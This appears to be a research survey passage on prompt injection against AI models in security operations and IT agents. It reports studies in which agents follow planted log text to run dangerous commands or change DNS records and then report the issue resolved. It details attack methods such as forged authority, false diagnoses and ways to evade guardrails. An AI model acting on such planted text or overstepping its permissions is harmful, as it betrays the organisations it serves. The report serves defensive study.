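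Nakajima put the text in the settings of a scheduled task, which is a program that Windows starts at set times. The text began with closing brackets, so that it seemed to end the tool's output and start a new item, and went on with a false order from an administrator. It therefore combined forged structure with false authority. One version hid evidence by telling the model to report that it had found no threat. Another misled the investigator by having the model accuse a legitimate Microsoft update task and invent reasons for the accusation. (The talk also covers attacks that make the model run commands, which belong with systems that can act.)

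Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding evidence. He tested four models with four versions of the investigator's request, running each combination 50 times for a total of 800 trials. Request A listed the steps of the review and required an answer in an exact JSON format with a verdict, a confidence score and reasons. Requests B to D were progressively more casual, and D asked for a quick look and a sentence of impressions.

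| Request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact JSON format) | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| C | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| D (most casual) | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

Qwen3-235B never failed with the strict format, but it failed every time when the investigator asked for a short evaluation instead. No change of model in the table makes as large a difference. Nakajima's explanation is that a fixed format and fixed goals leave the planted text less room to change the answer or divert the task.

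This seems to conflict with the results on GPT-4o mini, where text falsely claiming authority still changed a third of the labels to benign despite constrained output. The difference may be that Nakajima's models were given the required format before they read the evidence, and had to give reasons and list suspicious items, whereas Pandey and Bhujang applied their constraint to the output afterwards. Making the model look for evidence could protect its verdict, but restricting only the form of the answer can't repair a judgement that the planted text has already changed.

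Nakajima's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format, because request A, unlike the others, also told the model what signs of an intrusion to look for. In addition, the planted text dictated a plain sentence, which doesn't fit the JSON answer. An attacker who expected JSON could write the text to suit it, and would probably succeed more often than the reported 0% to 12%.

### False explanations instead of instructions

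Direct overrides have become a poor test of newer models, but an attacker can instead plant a false explanation of the evidence. This can work better than an instruction because the model's task includes weighing explanations.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, showed this with malicious programs instead of logs. They added text to each program that never runs but that an analysis tool extracts with everything else. In it, they claimed that the program belonged to a real security product and that its suspicious abilities, such as capturing the screen, were normal features of that product. Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called 35 Windows programs malicious, but it called 30 of them benign after the change. When the researchers put direct overrides in the same programs, it changed none of its verdicts to benign.

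GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted better, but the false story often lowered their severity rating or confidence, even when they still called the program malicious. Under the researchers' strict measure, an attack succeeds only if the verdict changes from malicious to benign, while their soft measure counts any downgrade from malicious. The soft measure matters to a SOC that handles alerts in order of severity, because a downgraded alert may wait for hours.

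The newest results are in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, published in late November 2026. Canale simulated the logs of a large cloud company and asked two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, to judge alerts, instructing them in the prompt to treat every field as untrusted data. A confident "benign" verdict closed the alert.

Canale ran the same simulated attacks with and without fixed instructions planted in their fields. Even when planted in every field the attacker could write, the text led Flash-Lite to close only one extra case and Gemini 4 to close no extra cases. The text sometimes had the opposite effect. Flash-Lite kept open three cases it would otherwise have closed, and Gemini 4 became more likely to call a case malicious.

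Canale then used another model as the attacker. It wrote a text, was told only whether the target had closed the case, and tried again. Flash-Lite closed 22% of the cases after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a ticket number in a justification or a program name suggesting an approved repair. Telling a model to treat these fields as data doesn't help much here, because a cover story is data that the model is supposed to weigh.

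These percentages leave out the cases that the models closed with no planted text, which were 19 of 46 for Flash-Lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4. In a related test, the models removed about 90% of false alarms but also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. So a model can dismiss a large share of real attacks through ordinary misjudgement, and a test of planted text that doesn't measure this first may count those mistakes as effects of the planted text.

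### One success in ten tries, or ten in ten

All of these rates are for a single attempt, but real attackers make many attempts and their intrusions leave many records. This can help or hurt the attacker, depending on what they need.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 11.8% average that remained under constrained output on GPT-4o mini, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.882^10, or about 71.5%. At LogInject's 8.4%, it is about 58%.

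This calculation applies to an attacker who needs only one success and loses nothing by failing. Such an attacker might try to get a false contact address into any one of a team's daily reports, or repeat the same probe every night until the model dismisses it once. A defence that stops nearly nine in ten attempts is only a modest obstacle to them.

An intruder who has to stay hidden must fool the model on every record if the model judges each one separately and a single correct label starts an investigation. If the chance of success on one record is *p*, the chance of success on all *n* records is *p*^*n*. Even at 68%, the rate for false authority against undefended labels, the intruder's chance is below half with two records and about 2% with ten.

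How the software groups records therefore matters as much as the success rate. If it puts all ten records in one prompt and asks for one summary, the attacker may no longer need ten successes, because a forged verdict in one record could change how the model describes all of them. The 60.4% success rate with a store of 10 logs shows that one planted entry can alter a summary of several, but that test measured whether the model passed on a false address, not whether it hid an intrusion.

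Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful because a model at a low-randomness setting tends to give the same answer to the same input. When Canale ran one set of 169 alerts a second time, every verdict was the same. Sending an identical request ten times may therefore amount to one attempt. Assuming independence would then overstate the danger from repeated attempts and understate the danger that one reliable trick will hide a whole intrusion. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is 11.8% rather than 71.5%, and the chance of hiding all ten records is 68% rather than 2%.

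Averaging across attacks can also distort the estimated risk from repeated attempts. The 11.8% combines attacks that succeeded up to 38% of the time with others that never worked, and repeating those doesn't help an attacker. Calculating the chance of at least one success in ten attempts separately for each of the 12 combinations of task and planted text under constrained output gives an average of about 45%, not 71.5%. An attacker who uses forged structure against summaries has about a 99% chance.

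Canale's retries succeeded less often than independent attempts would have. If each attempt against Flash-Lite had an independent 22% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 63% of cases within four attempts and 86% within eight. The measured figures were 37% and 56%. For Gemini 4, independence predicts about 52% after four attempts, but the measured figure was still 17%. Some cases were probably easy to hide and others nearly impossible, so the first attempt succeeded on most of the easy ones. The shortfall is large for both models, though the samples are small, with 27 cases for Flash-Lite and 24 for Gemini 4.

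Failed attempts can also work against the attacker. More than 80% of the attempts in this test led the models to call the case malicious, and a SOC could treat a run of odd cover stories as evidence in its own right. When Canale ran the attacker against a complete detection system with Gemini 4 as the last stage, it tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time the same attack had raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach.

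## What can planted text do when the model can also act?

A wrong label or summary does harm only when somebody relies on it, but a model that can act may do harm before anyone reads its answer. Researchers have attacked models with very different powers, from an assistant that could only show the user a link to an agent that could redirect a company's web traffic and email. The attacker does much the same thing in each case, usually sending some web requests or an error report with a few planted sentences.

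### A link in a summary

Google Cloud customers can ask Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant built into the cloud console, about their own logs. According to *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, an attacker could plant instructions in the user agent of a web request and wait for the customer to ask something that made the assistant read the logs. The question did not have to be about that request; in Tenable's example, the user asks about the latest run of a cloud function.

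The assistant's answer could then include a legitimate-looking link chosen by the attacker. Users could see the log entry behind it only if they clicked "Additional prompt details". Most would therefore see only Google's assistant recommending a page, which is more convincing than most phishing emails.

The user still had to click the link and then, for example, type in a password. Tenable also warned that an attacker might misuse the assistant's connections to other systems, but the steps it published led to the link.

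Tenable reported the problem on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it on 2 January 2025 and said on 5 March that it had fixed it. Tenable published the advisory on 19 March and rated the risk medium. Google's fix was to stop rendering links in log summaries, so the reader now sees the full address as plain text. The planted text still reaches the model and could still lead it to describe the log falsely. But the fix works however the attacker words the instruction, because it changes how the console displays the model's answer.

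### Commands copied from a log

When an agent can run commands, planted text can do harm without anyone clicking on anything. In LogJack, Shah measured how often such an agent tries to run a command it has read in a log. The agent investigated faults on AWS. It had three tools for reading data and two for acting, one for AWS commands and one for any command on the machine. Shah's software recorded the commands without running them, so the tests show what the models tried to do.

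Shah planted 32 texts in logs, error reports and the output of software builds. Some were obvious attempts to override the model's instructions, while others looked like a repair from the company's own procedures, with an invented procedure number. The planted commands would have widened an account's permissions, changed settings, sent data out or run a program from the internet. Shah tested eight models on each text five times, for 160 trials per model, and also ran 50 trials per model on ten logs that contained realistic errors but no attack.

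The table gives the results when the prompt told the agent it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. A planted command counts as copied only if the agent's first dangerous command matched it word for word.

| Model | Copied the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Flagged the attack | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
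| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Counting only exact copies of the planted command understates the attacker's influence. Devstral 2 copied the command in about 16% of trials but issued some dangerous command in 58%. With harmless logs, it issued a dangerous command in 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the address the command would have sent data to, and issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

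Planted instructions also worked better when disguised. GPT-4o did not follow one obvious override in any of five trials, but it followed a text with an invented procedure number in all five. Devstral 2 justified a command that would have widened an account's permissions on the grounds that the logs documented the solution.

Noticing an attack did not reliably stop a model from issuing dangerous commands. The two Claude models flagged most of the planted texts, yet Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 31 of its 160 trials and Opus 4.6 in 25. None of Sonnet's dangerous commands were copies of the planted one, but it issued none on harmless logs, so the planted text probably prompted them. Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted text, so the attack may have changed which dangerous commands it chose more than how often it chose one.

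Shah's software used simple text patterns to flag dangerous commands, and the patterns covered access to credentials as well as destructive changes. Some of the Claude models' commands may therefore have been reasonable steps in an investigation. Llama's 44% on harmless logs is harder to justify. Some of those logs described past incidents and listed the repairs staff had already made. These were included to test whether a model would repeat the repairs, which can break a working system even without an attacker.

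Shah then added an instruction to investigate and report without executing any fixes. Llama still copied the planted command in 30% of trials, but Gemini did so in only three trials, Opus and Qwen in one each, and the other four models in none. No model issued a dangerous command on the harmless logs. This is a large effect for a single instruction, but the instruction also rules out the repairs that the agent was given action tools to make. A team that wants only reports can remove those tools, and then it doesn't matter whether the model follows the instruction.

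The problem extends beyond AWS and debugging. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) planted text in tickets, alerts and logs for network operations, and three small open models chose an unsafe tool action in 82.5% of 240 trials.

### What does 0 out of 160 show?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command in 160 trials in Shah's main test, but its true rate may not be zero. If each trial independently has probability *p* of success for the attacker, the chance of no successes in 160 trials is (1 − *p*)^160. That chance is about 2.5% when *p* is 2.3%, and smaller when *p* is higher, so Shah gives 2.3% as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an attacker would succeed about once in every 44 attempts.

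Even this limit may be too low, because the 160 trials reused 32 texts and may not have been independent. If the model always reacted to the same text in the same way, the result would amount to 0 out of 32, which gives an upper limit of about 11%.

The calculation also applies only to texts like the ones Shah wrote. Because that set was fixed, the calculation can't show what would happen if an attacker read each refusal and tried a different text. And it covers only exact copying, not the other dangerous commands that Sonnet issued.

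### A false diagnosis and a harmful repair

Shah's planted texts mostly handed the agent a finished command. AIOpsDoom, an attack presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, instead gives the agent a reason to choose a harmful repair itself. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, aimed it at agents for IT operations, which respond to faults by reading telemetry, finding a cause and proposing or carrying out a repair. The attacker has no account on the system and doesn't know which model the agent uses. The attack has five steps:

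1. The attacker scans the target's public website to learn what software it runs, and a crawler collects the pages and forms that accept input.
2. The attacker prepares a short text in two parts, consisting of a plausible but false cause for a fault and a repair that fits this cause but weakens the system.
3. A program sends faulty requests with the text in every field it can change, including the addresses of pages that don't exist. Many of the requests fail, and the application logs the failures along with the text.
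4. The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
5. The agent searches the telemetry for a cause, finds the attacker's explanation and adopts the repair that comes with it.

In one demonstration on a social network application, 120 requests left planted text in 29 telemetry records. The text attributed the errors to a web server that did not support the current encryption software, and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker controlled. The agent checked several performance measurements first, then reached the logs and the planted text in its fifth step. It gave the false cause as its diagnosis and recommended the attacker's upgrade.

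The agent also added the web server's exact version, which it had looked up itself and the attacker had not supplied. Someone checking the report before approving the repair would find this detail correct, which made the attacker's story more convincing.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, ranging from 82% to 97% across applications. The hotel booking application had the lowest rate because the attacker could write only to the web addresses in its telemetry, and encoding garbled the text by replacing spaces and punctuation with codes.

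The AIOpsDoom attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's rate in LogJack was much lower, at 52.5%, but the two tests measure different things. AIOpsDoom fits its text to the target and counts any equivalent repair as a success, whereas LogJack's 52.5% includes only exact copies.

To find out how much the false diagnosis mattered, the researchers replaced it with ten well-known override phrases, each followed by a harmful repair. They tested these on the social network application with GPT-4o, where the original attack had worked most easily. None succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in about 54% of the runs and ignored it in about 43%.

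An agent can act on a false diagnosis without abandoning its task, as a bare command would require, because the diagnosis contains the kind of cause and repair it is looking for. The cover stories that led models to dismiss alerts worked in much the same way, but here the agent also changes the system based on its conclusion.

The 90% counts repairs that the agent proposed, not systems that the attacker took over. Another model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The applications had no real fault, so the only alternative to the planted explanation was the true one, that somebody was sending bad requests. During a real outage, there would be more evidence against the planted explanation. The simulated defenders knew nothing about this kind of attack. In a further test, the researchers' own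 defence, AIOpsShield, stopped every attack by removing the outsider's text before the agent read it.

### A false error report on a developer's computer

A coding agent often runs on the developer's computer, where it can reach their files, passwords and access keys. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes Agentjacking, an attack on such agents that begins with the public Sentry key in a website's code.

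Tenet's researchers used such a key to send a false error report, with a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked the agent to fix the open Sentry errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command in the false advice, which downloaded and started a package that Tenet controlled. The package ran with the developer's permissions, so a criminal's version could have stolen cloud keys, passwords for code repositories and other secrets.

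According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on three popular coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. In LogJack, by contrast, an instruction not to execute fixes stopped most models. That instruction ruled out a kind of action, so the model didn't need to judge which text to trust, but a developer who wants the agent to fix errors can't use it.

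Tenet's post also reported results from outside its own machines. Tenet counted more than 100 agents that acted on its planted errors "in controlled testing", and said it had confirmed this at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes these as agents at more than 100 organisations that ran Tenet's test code. This is stronger evidence that ordinary set-ups are vulnerable than a laboratory test would be, but no criminal was involved and the count isn't a success rate. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those with a Sentry key that outsiders could find, but many of them may have no agent that reads Sentry's reports.

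On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the attack. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter for the exact text Tenet had used. The filter won't stop a reworded attack, but Sentry can't easily tell false reports from real ones, because its service exists to accept reports from strangers' browsers.

Tenet has a commercial interest in these findings. The post concludes that only a control on the running agent can still catch the attack, and Tenet sells that kind of protection. Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, reported the company's launch on 17 June, eight days after the post. Sentry's reply supports the basic mechanism, but the success rate and the counts come only from Tenet.

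### A blocked request that redirects a company's traffic

Tenet presented its next attack, Ghostjacking, at DEF CON 34 on 9 August 2026. It targeted agents connected to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare, which carries and filters its customers' web traffic. In the most serious demonstration, the planted text was in the user agent of a request that Cloudflare's firewall had blocked and logged. The text was disguised as a security scanner's finding about the company's DNS records, which direct its web traffic and email.

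When an analyst asked the agent to review blocked requests, the agent read the finding and made "repairs" to the DNS records that let the attacker receive the company's web and email traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

The agent could do this only because of its permissions. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a Cursor agent with one MCP connection for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing settings. With only the first connection, the agent could have misled the analyst about the blocked request but could not have changed the records.

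Tenet also tried the attack on Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and reported success nine times out of ten. If that means ten runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even 55% would be striking, because the same model never copied a planted command in Shah's 160 trials.

The two results are compatible because Claude Code surrounds the model with its own instructions and tools, and Tenet wrote its text for one task. Tenet could also adapt its texts, as it showed in a separate laboratory test where one AI session devised an attack on another. The attacking session learned from each refusal what wording the target would accept, and revised its text until it succeeded. Shah used a fixed set of texts, which could not measure resistance to an attacker that adapts.

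The Datadog version used the public client tokens in website code. Tenet found more than 2,700 of them, and the researchers used one to plant a false urgent alert. When an engineer asked about errors, Claude Code read the alert and ran a command that sent out secrets and cloud credentials.

In the Sentry version, the planted report first went to Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer adopted the attacker's false fix as its own finding and passed it to Cursor, which trusted Seer and ran the malicious code. A coding agent that distrusts raw error reports might still accept the same text from Seer. Splitting the work between two agents adds no protection if the second trusts the first's conclusions.

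A company is at risk only if an agent reads the relevant logs and can also do something harmful. Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, six of them in the Fortune 500. That is a better guide to the known exposure than the claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The article's figures are for how many of those companies use each product, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog.

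Tenet notified Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. In August it said that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk, and that the three companies acknowledged they could not solve the rest on their side. Anthropic patched a separate flaw in Claude Desktop that let a malicious document send data past the program's network restrictions. That flaw could be fixed by repairing a faulty check in ordinary software, but Cloudflare has no equivalent fault to repair when it accurately logs what a blocked visitor sent.

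PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. The tests show that an agent with these permissions can cause this damage, but not that criminals have done so.

### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Real attackers have tried to plant instructions for agents. StepSecurity, a security company, reported that a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw searched public code repositories for weaknesses between 21 February and 2 March 2026. The account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Datadog was one of its targets, and Datadog staff described the attack in *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper).

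The attacker opened two issues, which are public reports of problems, in a Datadog repository where Claude sorted new issues. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Datadog's account, the planted text told Claude to label every issue, add the attacker to the file that lists who is responsible for the code, and send a message to Datadog's Slack workspace. Claude identified the text as malicious and went on sorting. The attempt failed, but it is the closest real case to Agentjacking because an outsider used a public report to attack an agent with some power to act.

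Pillar Security, another vendor, reports a similar failure in a repository that used Claude Code to review proposed changes. An attacker replaced the project's AI configuration file with hostile instructions, and Claude Code refused them within 82 seconds.

The same campaign did break into other projects. InfoQ (2026) reported that the attacker ran code in five of the seven repositories it targeted. But it got in through ordinary flaws in the projects' automated workflows. One workflow, for example, ran an outsider's proposed code with the project's own permissions. These break-ins show what an AI attacker can do, but they aren't evidence that planted text fooled a defender's model.

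Pillar Security also describes a later stage that did use the victims' own agents. After stealing credentials from the security company Aqua, the attacker published a malicious extension for a popular code editor. The extension started any coding agents it found on a developer's computer, with as few restrictions as possible, and prompted them to collect and send out secrets. An earlier attack on Amazon Q Developer, which Shah mentions, put a prompt to delete cloud resources into another editor extension. Both attacks prompted the agent through software on the developer's computer, which requires far more access than planting a sentence in a web request.

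The strongest report of criminals using prompt injection in break-ins comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Mandiant responded in March 2026 to attacks linked to a group called TeamPCP, which had compromised software that other organisations relied on. The group's techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners based on language models. The scanners are especially relevant to a SOC because they have to read hostile material. The report confirms that the group used prompt injection, but not how much of the damage the technique caused.

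In Mandiant's more detailed example, a test, its own staff got a client's internal assistant to copy private code to an outside account they controlled by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The network restrictions did not stop the transfer because the assistant had permission to send code to GitHub.

Planted instructions have also become more common on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Forcepoint, a security company, published ten examples. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one written to make agents with command-line access delete files, and another written to trigger a $5,000 payment. These attempts have no confirmed victims.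 Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites. By August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for the technique.

None of these reports confirms an attack in which text planted in a log made a SOC's agent damage the organisation's own systems. Such an attack could be hard to recognise because the agent would use permissions it already had. After an attack like the Cloudflare one, the audit log would show an authorised agent changing a DNS record. To find out why the agent made the change, an investigator would also need to know what it had read.

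## Can filters, prompts and model training keep planted instructions out?

The most direct defence against these attacks is to stop planted text from influencing the model. The developers of a SOC assistant can mark log text as data, delete suspicious phrases, or add a guardrail (a separate filter or classifier that checks text before the model reads it). The company that makes the model can train it to ignore instructions in data. These methods stop many known attacks but do much worse against an attacker who keeps rewriting the text. Replacing outsiders' text with placeholders is more reliable, but it removes evidence that a SOC may need.

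### Marking log text as data

Software can mark log text as data by putting it between tags or special symbols and telling the model how to treat what is inside them. Spotlighting is one published version of this method. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the data so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both are easy to add and need no change to the model. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on GPT-4o mini, tags and a warning cut the attacker's average success rate by about a third.

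Both methods do better than that on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated everyday tasks for agents, as long as the attacks stay the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that AgentDojo's ready-made attack texts succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these methods. The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, which changes the text in response to the defence. A program proposed and scored texts, then had a language model rewrite the most promising ones for the next round. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both methods. People in an online competition with over 500 participants found another 265 successful texts against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

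One successful planted instruction presented the attacker's task as a credential check that company policy required before the user's request could go ahead. Emphasising the user's request doesn't help if the model accepts the planted step as part of it. An attacker can also imitate the tag that marks the end of the data. Software can prevent that by choosing a random tag for every prompt, but random tags don't stop an attacker from inventing a policy.

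### Removing suspicious phrases

A scrubber is ordinary code that searches each field for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and replaces them with a neutral marker. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same text. It helped protect GPT-4o mini against forged log markers, which have a recognisable form. But it only catches listed wording, so an attacker can evade it by choosing other words. The filter Sentry added for Tenet's exact text is an extreme example of this limitation.

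Many models already ignore the best-known phrases. The overrides that Pasquini and colleagues tested failed even without a scrubber, and the false diagnoses that worked contained none of these phrases. A longer list might catch some of those diagnoses, but words such as "upgrade", "failed" and "approved" are common in genuine logs, and deleting them would damage records that analysts need.

### Guardrails and the log around the text

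A guardrail classifier is usually a small model that has learned from examples of harmless prompts and known attacks to tell them apart, so it doesn't need a list of phrases. The software can block or remove any text the classifier flags.

Shah tested four guardrails on LogJack's 32 planted texts in April 2026. The test software passed every tool result to the guardrails and recorded their verdicts without blocking anything.

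| Guardrail | Planted texts caught |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| Protect AI's open classifier | 1 of 32 |
| AWS's Bedrock guardrail | No result, because it does not inspect tool results |

The one text that Prompt Shield caught openly announced a system override. Protect AI's classifier also flagged one of the harmless logs, so it raised as many false alarms as correct alerts. With only 32 texts, the true detection rates could be higher, but a result as low as one catch in 32 would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 16%.

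The guardrails did detect the same texts when Shah presented them without the log formatting, though the paper gives no counts for this. Shah calls the effect contextual camouflage. Classifiers learn mostly from blunt attacks in ordinary prose. In a log, the planted sentence comes with a timestamp, a severity level, a service name and perhaps technical details of a crash, which make it look like routine operations. Genuine error messages also contain instructions to run a command or change a setting, so a guardrail that flagged every such message would be useless to a SOC.

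A vendor's demonstration on isolated attack texts is therefore a poor guide to how a guardrail will perform on logs. A SOC would need to test the guardrail on its own log formats, with attack text planted in the fields that outsiders can write to.

The AWS result has a different cause. LogJack's agent fetched its logs through tool calls, as agents generally do, and the guardrail doesn't check what those calls return. A team that switched it on could reasonably assume it was screening the logs. Shah reported the Prompt Shield result to Microsoft and the Model Armor result to Google, which answered that guardrail bypasses were outside its reward programme, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

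Camouflage only partly explains why detectors miss planted text. Pasquini and colleagues tested Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and a research detector called DataSentinel on their false diagnoses, checking each line of telemetry separately so that a long log couldn't hide the planted text. The first two caught none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line. The researchers think the detectors missed so many partly because telemetry differs from the prose they were trained on, and partly because a false diagnosis fits the agent's task. A detector can't recognise a false diagnosis without information about what really caused the fault.

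An attacker who can adapt succeeds even more often. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth detector, PIGuard. One of their texts said that a new company policy required deleting a temporary file whenever somebody moved a meeting. A filter strict enough to block that would also block many real office memos. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem, although the researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

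When a filter detects planted instructions in a record, it is safer to keep the record and tell the analyst than to discard it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which Prompt Guard discarded every document it flagged, along with the information the agent needed. It blocked most of the attacks, but the agent finished the user's real task only 16% of the time. In a SOC, discarding flagged records could also help an intruder, who could add an obvious override phrase to a request to keep the model from seeing it. The detection is worth reporting because a web visitor has little innocent reason to put instructions for an AI model in a header.

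### How much does the attacker need to know?

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences addressed only jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and the rest dealt with prompt injection. Whether these results apply to a SOC depends on how much the attacker can learn. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave some attacks feedback such as the detector's confidence score after each try. Someone who plants text in an online shop's logs normally gets no reply from the SOC's model, and a long series of attempts may alert the analysts.

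This is a fair objection, and it means 95% is a poor estimate of what an ordinary intruder would achieve. But some of the attacks worked with much less information. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the data. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, the instruction must have come from the data, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated attack designed without knowledge of MELON still beat it 76% of the time. Full knowledge of the method raised that to 95%, because the attacker could write text telling the model to do nothing harmful whenever it was only summarising.

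Human attackers succeeded in every scenario the researchers gave them, even with limited feedback. An attacker can also subscribe to the same commercial model and guardrail the target uses and practise in private before sending the target any requests. The attacker in AIOpsDoom didn't even need to know which model the agent used.

The main lesson Nasr and colleagues draw is that researchers should attack their own defences as hard as they can before publishing, because even a defence that passes every test may be unsound. Model developers have since started to do this, and their results show more clearly what training can achieve.

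### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Developers train a model to resist planted instructions by giving it many tasks whose data contains them, and rewarding it for completing the user's task without following them. Two early methods did badly against attackers who adapted to the defense. AgentDojo's fixed attack texts succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, their attack succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating the developer's instructions.

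Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to hijack. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with new kinds of attack. In the worst case, an attacker hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other copy. The sample is small, and the researchers chose tasks on which the original model was already weak, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

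They attribute this to the attack tool, which keeps rewording any good trick it finds. The model then practises on thousands of versions of a few attacks and learns little about others. The researchers therefore built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, which matters because some hardened agents give up when data looks suspicious.

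PIPETTE's check suits office tasks, where forwarding a private file is clearly unrelated to summarising an email. It would probably help less against a false diagnosis, because when a user asks an agent to find and repair a fault, installing an upgrade that seems to repair it serves the request.

### How well do the newest models resist?

Gray Swan (2026), which tests models for AI developers, launched a public tracker of model safety on 1 December. It pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, planted instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's models did nearly as well. The figure for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, was 94.3%. Open models generally did worse, so a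 SOC that runs one on its own machines to keep its logs private may lose much of this resistance to planted instructions.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures, which show that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. About one planted instruction in 35 still worked, compared with one direct attempt in 10,000.

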